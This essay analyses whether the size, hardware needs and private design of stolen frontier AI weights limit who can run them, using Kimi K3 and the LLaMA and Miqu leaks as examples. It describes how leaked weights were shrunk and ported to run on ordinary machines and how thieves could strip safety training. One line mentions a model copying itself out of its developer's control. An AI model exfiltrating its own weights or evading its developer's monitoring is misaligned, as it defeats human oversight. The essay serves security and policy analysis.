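# Whether the size and serving needs of stolen frontier AI models limit who can use them next

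## What a recipient of stolen weights holds, and what it takes to run them

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or instructions to other software by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data, and they hold everything the model has learned to do. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND on how to protect weights, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers store the weights in a set of files called a checkpoint, and anyone who copies those files gets the model's abilities without paying for training.

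A thief can also pass the copy on, and people disagree about how much the next holders can do with it. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Its developer usually keeps the design private and builds the model to run on particular software and chips. Any of these obstacles might stop a recipient or only slow one down.

RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irretrievably. The candidates are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

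Size hinders the first theft more than later copying. The first thief has to move terabytes out of a company that can watch its own network, and RAND expects the bulk to make such copying easier to monitor or prevent. Once the files are out, the developer can't see further copies being made. The problem for recipients, meaning everyone who gets the weights from the first thief directly or down a chain, is running the model. RAND names only two prerequisites for that, computing power and the model's architecture, or internal design. It estimates that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes; three English words make about four). It considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the weights' structure. That price applies only once a machine is running the model,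 and most of a recipient's difficulties come before that point.

### How a model turns weights into text

Inference means running a trained model to get output. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, divide it into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, and the chip's calculation speed limits how fast this goes. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every token and uses each one only once per fetch, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory therefore tends to matter more than raw computing power for someone trying to run a very large model.

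Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces this fetching. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The weights used to produce one token are called the model's active parameters. The design reduces the work per token but not the storage needed. Patel and Singh point out that all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

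### Kimi K3, the running example

There is little public evidence about stolen frontier models in use, so people debating the question rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The most useful example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026 and released for download on July 27.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to its model card. Each layer but one has 896 experts, of which 16 process any given token, along with two shared experts that process every token. The model therefore has 104 billion active parameters per token, under 4 percent of the total.

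K3 performed nearly as well as the strongest proprietary models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that it trailed both. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, while Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. The next-best open-weight model scored 51.

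The gap was much wider in hacking. The British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests. Such safeguards run around the model on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them either.

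In October 2026, Moonshot AI released a stronger successor to K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, and the download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so what people learned about fitting K3 into memory should mostly carry over.

### From a file to a working model

To turn a checkpoint into a working model, a recipient needs enough memory, code that matches the model's design, chips fast enough for the purpose, and a set of small supporting parts.

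The most obvious requirement is memory. The checkpoint of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* comes in 96 files, many of them about 17 gigabytes (GB) each in a public copy. Running the model at full speed requires holding the contents of all of them in fast memory at once. A program can instead keep part of the model in ordinary memory or on disk, which is called offloading. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a maker of free software for running models, notes that K3 still works this way, but much more slowly.

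A recipient also needs code to run the weights. A checkpoint is a set of numbers, and a program must combine them in the right order and with the right operations to produce sensible output. K3 has two unusual components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and free programs could not run it until their developers added support for both.

Frontier models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The number and speed of the chips a recipient needs depend on how they will use the model. Someone who can wait overnight for an answer can use a much slower system than a business serving thousands of customers.

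A recipient also needs the software and conventions that surround the weights. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, drawn in K3's case from a vocabulary of about 160,000. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives gibberish. The prompt format marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Tool software lets the model search the web or run code and feeds the results back. Small mistakes in these parts can make the output much worse. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the tool software fails to return the model's earlier reasoning. Unsloth had to convert K3's prompt template for use with llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Moonshot and Unsloth had the original conventions to work from, but a recipient with only the weights would have to guess them.

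### Size, and how long copying takes

The size of a checkpoint follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights at about 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB). The published files total 1.56 TB, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

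About half of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the format puts weights in groups of 32 and gives each group a shared 8-bit scale factor. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of such formats, calculates that this adds 8/32 of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. The scale factors take up about 85 GB across all of K3. The rest of the difference comes from parts that Moonshot AI left at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the attention layers, the shared experts and the output layer among them. The dimensions it gives imply that these parts hold about 2 percent of the weights, and that storing them at 16 bits instead of 4 adds roughly another 85 GB.

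K3 would fill 5.6 TB if Moonshot AI had kept all of it at 16 bits. The size of a stolen model therefore depends a good deal on the precision its developer chose, and recipients can shrink it further by quantization, storing the weights with fewer bits at some loss of quality. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows how their models compare with K3 in size. Patel and Singh note only that reported figures for the largest models approach or exceed a trillion parameters, and that the exact specifications remain undisclosed.

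The weights are easy to copy. A connection of 1 gigabit per second transfers 1.56 TB in about three and a half hours, and one at a tenth of that speed takes about a day and a half. The files fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive, and copies don't degrade, so the tenth person in a chain holds exactly what the first thief held. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies already offering K3 through a single marketplace. That shows how fast a model of this size can spread, but Moonshot AI had been working with hosting companies before the release, so it is weaker evidence of what someone could do with the weights alone.

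### Speed

The speed at which a model can answer one user also comes down to a division:

ceiling in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. For models without experts, where every token needs all the weights, Patel and Singh divide this rate by the size of the weights to get the maximum number of tokens per second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Nvidia's H100 accelerator reads 3,350 GB per second, so it can generate at most 24 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 140). More arithmetic power would not raise that limit. Storing the weights at 4 bits would raise it to 96, because the chip would have a quarter as much data to read.

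A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active weights for each token, and K3's active weights don't all have the same precision. By the dimensions in SemiAnalysis, one expert has about 33 million weights. Each token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which comes to 49 billion weights, or 26 GB at 4.25 bits. The remaining 55 billion active weights are stored at 16 bits and take up 111 GB. K3 therefore reads about 137 GB per token, four fifths of it from parts that make up 2 percent of the model. Multiplying all 104 billion active weights by 4 bits would give only 52 GB and overestimate K3's maximum speed by a factor of more than two and a half.

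K3 has to read 137 GB from memory for each token, so the bandwidth of one H100 allows 24 tokens per second, and Nvidia's newer B200 allows 58. K3 doesn't fit on a single chip of either kind, so its operators have to spread it over many. The chips' bandwidths add up if they all work on the same token at once. If K3 fitted into a flagship phone, the phone's memory, at 77 GB per second, would need almost two seconds per token.

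When a model is offloaded to disk, the disk's speed limits how fast the model runs. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, calculates the time this adds as the bytes read from storage divided by the storage's speed. In the worst case, K3 would have to read all 137 GB from the drive for each token. At 7 GB per second, that would take about 20 seconds per token, so a 500-word answer would take more than three and a half hours.

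Real machines fall short of these ceilings, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a study that measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering one user at a time, found that the formula overestimates the gain from fast chips by a factor of three. The ceilings are also a poor guide to a developer's costs, because a developer answers many users at once and reads a weight once for all the tokens that need it. This lowers the cost per token as the number of users grows, a saving that someone running a stolen model alone doesn't get.

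### How far an open release can stand in for a theft

Someone who downloads K3 holds the same kind of files as someone who receives a stolen model of the same design and size. Both models need the same memory and run into the same bandwidth limits, so K3 is a fair test of the hardware needed to run such a stolen model.

Kimi K3 is a poor test of how recipients cope without help, because Moonshot AI worked to make it easy to run. The company chose the MXFP4 format for broad hardware compatibility and contributed code to vLLM, a free program for serving models to many users. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes what the company published with the weights, which included a technical report and parts of its own infrastructure, such as fast attention code and a library for communication between the model's experts. Moonshot AI's download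 page, *Kimi-K3*, provides commands for starting the model. K3's license also lets anyone run, modify and redistribute it, with extra conditions for large businesses, so companies and volunteers can work on it together in the open. People who did the same with a stolen model would risk legal trouble.

K3 is therefore close to a best case for recipients. The less a real thief took besides the weights, the worse off they would be. RAND points out that a model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, that many more employees need to know it, and that an engineer can leave with it memorized. A thief with enough access to copy the weights may well have the code too.

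### Two views

Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, but Unsloth offers a version cut down to 594 GB that can run on a single high-end workstation. The two main views of stolen weights reflect the opposite ends of this range. One is that running a frontier model well costs so much that a stolen copy is worth little to anyone without a data center. The other is that free tools soon make any leaked model run almost anywhere, so its size and private design protect it only briefly.

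They part on five questions:

1. Can recipients find enough memory to load the model?
2. How much of its ability survives when they shrink it to fit?
3. Can they run a private design without the developer's code?
4. Can they match the developer's speed and cost?
5. How much output does harmful use need, and who can produce that much?

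## The view that running costs limit what stolen weights are worth

The first view rests on what a model costs to use. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, set it out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought in February 2025. A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and scores higher the longer it reasons. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text from huge amounts of text. Staff at the leading companies were now telling reporters that further scaling brought only modest gains. Ord asked what would follow if most new ability came from inference instead.

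If training compute stays at around the level of GPT-4 while developers spend a hundred times as much on inference, a thief who takes the weights saves the cost of training one GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and training methods improve. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and running the model on a scale comparable to the leading services would cost far more than the developer spent on training.

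### Ord's arithmetic

An appendix to the essay compares the two bills. Leaving out post-training, the later phases that refine a model's behavior, the computing a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

N × D + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask the model and I the number of tokens per answer. Ord's round figures for a GPT-4-level model are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. N appears in both terms, so inference uses more compute than training once the model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that takes 10 billion answers. If each answer is a hundred times as long, it takes 100 million.

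A popular service quickly uses as much computing as went into training its model, but answering a thousand hard questions at 100,000 tokens each would take only a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The argument is therefore about large-scale use, as Ord acknowledges. Someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the total bill rose noticeably.

Ord also gives a rule of thumb for how far inference can stand in for training:

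effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model whose pre-training used 10^24 arithmetic operations is given 10,000 times the usual amount of inference, that is an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training, so the model should perform like one that took 10^26.8 operations to train, which Ord rounds to 10^27. In the scenario with the thief, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as much pre-training. A recipient who can't pay for that inference has a model that performs as if its developer had used a twenty-fifth of the computing to train it. On this view, much of what makes the developer's product impressive comes from the inference rather than the stolen files.

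The 0.7 is a rough midpoint. Earlier research put the exchange rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which would place the same model between 10^26 and 10^28. The rule also breaks down at some point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply to Ord from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the gains from inference shrink and then level off past a certain number of tokens. Such a plateau limits both the benefit of spending more on inference and the amount a thief has to spend to get everything the model can do.

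*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) provides better evidence for the view. Training a model to reason raised its score on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark by 34 percentage points. Only 6 of those points came without extra inference. The other 28 came from letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long, which makes each use up to 30 times as expensive.

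Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a model uses more tokens on a longer job, just as a person needs more hours. Such bills become a real obstacle only if they rise relative to what a person would charge for the same work. A criminal group with a stolen model would make the same comparison, and might pay thousands of dollars for a job that would otherwise take a skilled hacker a month.

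### Why Ord later wrote "somewhat"

Ord revised the essay in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in London. In the first version, Ord wrote that growth in inference would make securing weights less important. In the revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord expects this growth to make securing them "somewhat" less important, and assumes that training plateaus at the level of GPT-5 rather than GPT-4.

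A new paragraph probably explains the softer wording. It deals with thieves who don't want to run a large service but need very good performance on a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon, and can spend all their money on those tasks. Elsewhere in the report, Ord considers someone using 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a small number of important problems. Because more inference improves a model's abilities, more models can reach the level such people need. The trend that makes theft less attractive to a commercial rival could therefore make it more attractive to them.

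Ord also notes that inference can be spread over many sites and providers, while training works best in one giant data center. This further weakens the barrier, and Ord therefore expects monitoring data centers, checking cloud customers and restricting chip exports to do less to control who uses AI.

### Terrorist groups and states

A forum post from January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, applied similar reasoning to particular thieves a month before Ord. It considered the price of OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. If frontier models stay that expensive, terrorist groups that steal one will struggle to pay for much output. If a state steals one, whichever country has more chips and electricity can still outcompete the other. Fewer actors could then make full use of a stolen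 model, which would reduce the chance that the most reckless one does something all the others would have avoided.

The claim about states is right about who comes out ahead, but the thief may not need to be ahead. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, includes a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, so the Huawei site has the equivalent of about 105,000. That is as much as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A state with one such site could make heavy use of a stolen model.

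The post's author also saw a security risk. If developers can improve ability by using more compute at inference, their models can be smaller, and smaller models are easier to steal. One proposed defense caps how much data can leave a data center, but a smaller model needs a tighter cap, which is harder to enforce. So far this worry looks misplaced. Moonshot AI announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 18 months after a commenter on the post thought the age of trillion-parameter models was "very likely over".

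### When inference goes back into the weights

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a more serious objection under the same post. A developer can use expensive inference to make training data. When a model finds the right answer after a long search, the developer removes the dead ends and trains the next model on the rest, so that it learns to reach such answers more directly. A thief who steals the new model's weights then gets the benefit of the search without paying for it.

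Ord treats this as a second scenario and illustrates it with AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The program repeatedly searched through thousands of possible continuations and trained its network to predict the results. By the end, it had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best humans. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. So a thief who took only the network and couldn't afford the computing power to search would still have had a professional-level player, though one far weaker than the full system.

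In October 2025 Ord saw no sign that any company had got the full cycle to work for language models, but there is evidence of a milder version. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, compares what two OpenAI models needed to solve about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

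Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The estimate may overstate the ability of smaller models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. But even if costs fell half as fast, the burden of running costs that Ord describes would be temporary.

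Someone holding stolen weights would benefit from only part of this decline, however. Much of it comes from new models that are smaller or reason more concisely, and a stolen checkpoint doesn't improve by itself. It does get cheaper to run as serving software improves and chips get cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. But newer models offer the same ability for less, so over time there is less reason to run the stolen one.

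### Did training level off?

At OpenAI, Ord's assumption held for about a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend, but used less than its predecessor.

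The total computing used to train frontier language models has kept growing, by fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 update. These totals can rise even when pre-training doesn't grow, because reinforcement learning also takes computing. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4.

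The difference between the two kinds of training doesn't matter to a thief, because both change the weights that the thief copies. Ord's scenario treated post-training as a comparatively small one-off cost. Without that assumption, the value of stealing the newest model may not stay flat. For example, because of its extra training, a stolen copy of K3.1 Pro would be better than K3 but need no more memory.

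### Which bill is larger?

The claim that inference costs more than training holds up better, depending on what counts as training. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing included $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and everything else. Based on near-final projections, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's training spending that year at $4.1 billion, and the company's gross margin implies about $2.7 billion for inference. On these figures, inference was the smaller expense or at most an equal one.

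But most training spending goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million in 2024. Inference cost more than three times as much. A rival that already knows how to train a frontier model would save mainly the cost of the final run by stealing one, so Ord's comparison fits it well. A thief without that knowledge would also save the cost of experiments and failed attempts, and the total savings could exceed the cost of running even a large service.

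Both companies have since grown a lot. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Neither total separates inference from training, but they show how much it costs to compete with these companies at their own scale, which few thieves would attempt.

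### What a thief could earn

Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling access to a stolen model wouldn't be profitable, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the thief offered a model that OpenAI had not yet released, Banerjee expects that OpenAI would release its best model in response and win on price. The piece is a short list of possible motives for theft, which Banerjee says was written hastily.

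Reselling the weights looks a little more promising. Another state might pay $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much. The buyer couldn't make money by running a public service either, would learn little about how to train the next model, and could download an open-weight model that is only a couple of months behind.

Two of these claims have weakened. In early 2025, Anthropic took in only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, so a thief would have had to compete with a company selling below cost. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by the June 2026 quarter it took in $2.08 for every dollar spent on computing, including the training of new models. A rival that got the weights for free and ran them as efficiently as Anthropic could therefore charge less and still make money, at least until Anthropic lowered its prices. Banerjee's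 argument now depends on how much worse outsiders are at running the model.

Open-weight models also lag by more than a couple of months in hacking, which may be the ability a criminal buyer cares about most. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that lag at six to seven months in October 2026, which fits K3's failure on the Chrome tests. Stolen weights could therefore be worth a premium for about half a year.

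Price competition is irrelevant to the other motives Banerjee lists. A thief might strip out the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Activists might publish the weights on principle. Banerjee also lists the possibility that a model copies itself out of its developer's control.

Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. If a model made a company's research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way and might overtake the leader. Ord notes that companies could make their internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing, so such a model might exist for some time before the public heard of it.

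The leading companies take the use of AI to improve AI seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan built around this goal, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A thief would need a lot of computing power to use a stolen model this way, both to run many copies and to test the ideas they produce. Running costs would rule out most buyers, but the model would be worth the most to the few states that could afford to run it.

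## The view that open tools soon make any leaked model run anywhere

The opposing view draws on the leak of a Meta language model. In March 2023, about a week after the model appeared on the internet, a programmer in Bulgaria published free code that ran it on a laptop. People who hold this view expect volunteers to do much the same for any leaked model, writing whatever software is missing, shrinking the weights until they fit on common machines and sharing the results. Before long, they think, neither the model's size nor its private design would prevent anyone from running it.

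### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and that the largest could compete with the best models from Google and DeepMind.

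The restriction held for about a week. A user called llamanon then posted LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday, March 2, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to that Friday. Someone later proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's official code page, supposedly to save bandwidth. The torrent was still up days later, although the leaker had left in an identifier that Meta could have used to trace the copy. Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

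People spent that weekend getting the model to run at home. Analytics India Magazine reports that the smallest version at first needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory, about what 7 billion weights take up at 32 bits each. A free library that stores weights in fewer bits let it run on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a video game graphics card. Someone else ran it on an ordinary desktop processor, where it produced several words a second.

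On March 10, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on a laptop that night and the 13-billion version the next morning. The program had shrunk them to 4 GB and just under 8 GB. On March 12, Artem Andreenko got the smaller one working on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobby computer with 4 GB of memory, and a day later Anish Thite had it running on a Pixel 6 phone. Also on March 13, a Stanford lab released Alpaca, a version it had trained further to follow instructions.

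The smallest machines were barely usable. The Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone 26, so a 500-word answer would have taken nearly two hours on the Pi and almost five on the phone. The laptop was much faster, but it was a well-equipped MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, according to Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* (2023).

### What llama.cpp changed

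Meta's code required Nvidia hardware and its CUDA software, as well as PyTorch, a large framework for building AI programs. Gerganov rewrote the part that runs the model. His version used plain C and C++, required no other software to be installed, and did the arithmetic on the computer's main processor. The weights could then be stored in ordinary memory, which most people already own, instead of the memory on a graphics card.

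The other change was to the weights. Before running the model, a user converts its 16-bit weights to 4 bits each. This shrinks the file for the 7-billion-parameter version from about 14 GB to 4 GB. At 4 bits each, the weights alone would take up 3.5 GB, and most of the rest is shared scale factors like those in K3's format.

Memory speed limits how fast a model generates text for a single user, so quantization also made the model faster. Willison's *28 posts tagged "llama-cpp"* reproduces a note in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated the limits. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, can do about 200 times as much arithmetic as a MacBook's M2 chip but reads memory only about 20 times as fast, so the laptop should be only about 20 times slower for a single user. Reading memory at 100 GB per second, an M2 could generate at most 25 tokens per second from the 4 GB quantized file, compared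 with 7 from the 14 GB original.

In notes that survive in a copy titled *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, Gerganov wrote that the program "was hacked in an evening". At that point Gerganov had tried only the smallest LLaMA, and the 4-bit versions worked only on Apple's chips. Gerganov also had a head start, having already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

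The project has since grown a great deal, and a 2026 copy of *llama.cpp* lists support for weights from 1.5 to 8 bits and for several families of processors. In February 2026, Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Willison, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, 2026). One of their goals is to make llama.cpp work almost automatically with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most new open models use. If they succeed, a leaked model with a familiar design might need no porting.

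### Miqu, a leak that arrived ready to run

The second leak came close to that. On about January 28, 2024, someone calling themselves Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, to give its first customers something to work with. Mensch didn't ask for the files to be taken down, but commented under them that the poster "might consider attribution".

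*miqu-1-70b*, uploaded by miqudev, contains three versions of the leaked model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, all in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Anyone with that program and enough memory could run the model on the first day. The upload also included the prompt format.

Files like these are better for running a model than for changing it, because most training tools expect weights with more bits. Within days, a user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits. The conversion couldn't restore the precision that quantization had removed, and it raised the model's size to about 140 GB, but ordinary training software could now handle it. 152334H's page for the converted model, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, shows that it loads with standard Llama code and gives roughly the same answers as the leaked file. The page also lists 25 further-trained versions, 50 blends with other models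 and 14 new quantized copies. One user stacked overlapping slices of Miqu's layers to make a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*.

Miqu was also a strong model for its time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early community tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks and lost only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

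### What the weights give a thief

Security researchers reach a similar conclusion by comparing what a thief saves with what the thief still needs. RAND writes that stolen weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Sella Nevo, who leads the RAND center behind that study, explained the reasoning in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and probably much more in talent and infrastructure. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, some knowledge of machine learning and perhaps the exact architecture, which the weights don't always fully reveal. Nevo calls all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

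Nevo adds that the developer's other defenses stop working, because the developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's machines and a thief can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. LLaMA rarely refused in the first place. In June 2023, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) complained to Meta that LLaMA would write a letter asking for money in the name of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual misuse they cited, three months after the leak, was milder and consisted of people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder.

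Nevo puts the price of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy about 16 trillion tokens. Ord's formula has inference overtaking training at 10 trillion tokens for a model of that class, so the two sides roughly agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about how much inference a thief would want. Running a popular service takes trillions of tokens, while a criminal who needs 100 million would pay $500.

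That price understates what a thief would pay, because it assumes an efficient data center that serves many users at once. The equipment is also "small potatoes" only relative to the cost of training a frontier model. A few hundred thousand dollars is trivial next to $78 million, but many criminal groups couldn't afford it.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a stolen model loses its value once developers release better ones. Nevo agreed that this matters in a race between countries, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less for abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. This is a good answer to Banerjee's point that open-weight models soon catch up, at least for a thief who wants one dangerous ability rather than the best model. It works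 less well for hacking, because defenders can use the intervening months to fix the weaknesses that the stolen model would find.

### Waiting for costs to fall

The view can be right even if recipients can't run the model right away. The first system with a given ability is the most expensive, and matching it gets cheaper every year as methods and chips improve. Similarly, researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but most people had no computer fast enough to use it until the early 1990s. Governments lost most of their control over strong encryption once it no longer needed expensive machines and could run on home computers.

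People can keep a stolen model in the same way until they are able to run it, because nobody can recall every copy. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a dollar will buy about seven times as much performance in five years. Some groups that can't afford to run a stolen model in 2026 could probably run it in 2031.

The cryptography example, however, fits a slower version of the view than LLaMA does. RSA took more than a decade to reach ordinary users, and a developer or government could do a lot to prepare in that time.

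New models can also do more with fewer weights. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a model with 27 billion parameters and claimed that it beat their previous open flagship, which has 397 billion, on all the major coding benchmarks. The flagship takes up 807 GB, while Willison ran a 16.8 GB version of the new model at about 25 tokens per second. This supports the broader worry that powerful abilities spread, but someone who had a stolen copy of the flagship would still have to handle an 807 GB model.

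### Why LLaMA is a weak precedent for frontier models

LLaMA was easy to run on small computers largely because Meta had made it small. Meta's announcement promoted it to researchers without much infrastructure, and the paper emphasized that the 13-billion-parameter version was a tenth the size of GPT-3 and could run on a single GPU. Willison quoted that passage in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), before the leak. The version run on a Raspberry Pi was smaller still, and much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month.

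The table compares the leaked models with K3. The 16-bit sizes are calculated from the number of parameters, and the 4-bit size of the largest LLaMA is estimated by shrinking it in the same proportion as the smallest.

| Model | At 16 bits per weight | At about 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 14 GB | 4 GB |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 26 GB | just under 8 GB |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | about 37 GB |
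| Miqu, 70 billion | 140 GB | 41 GB |
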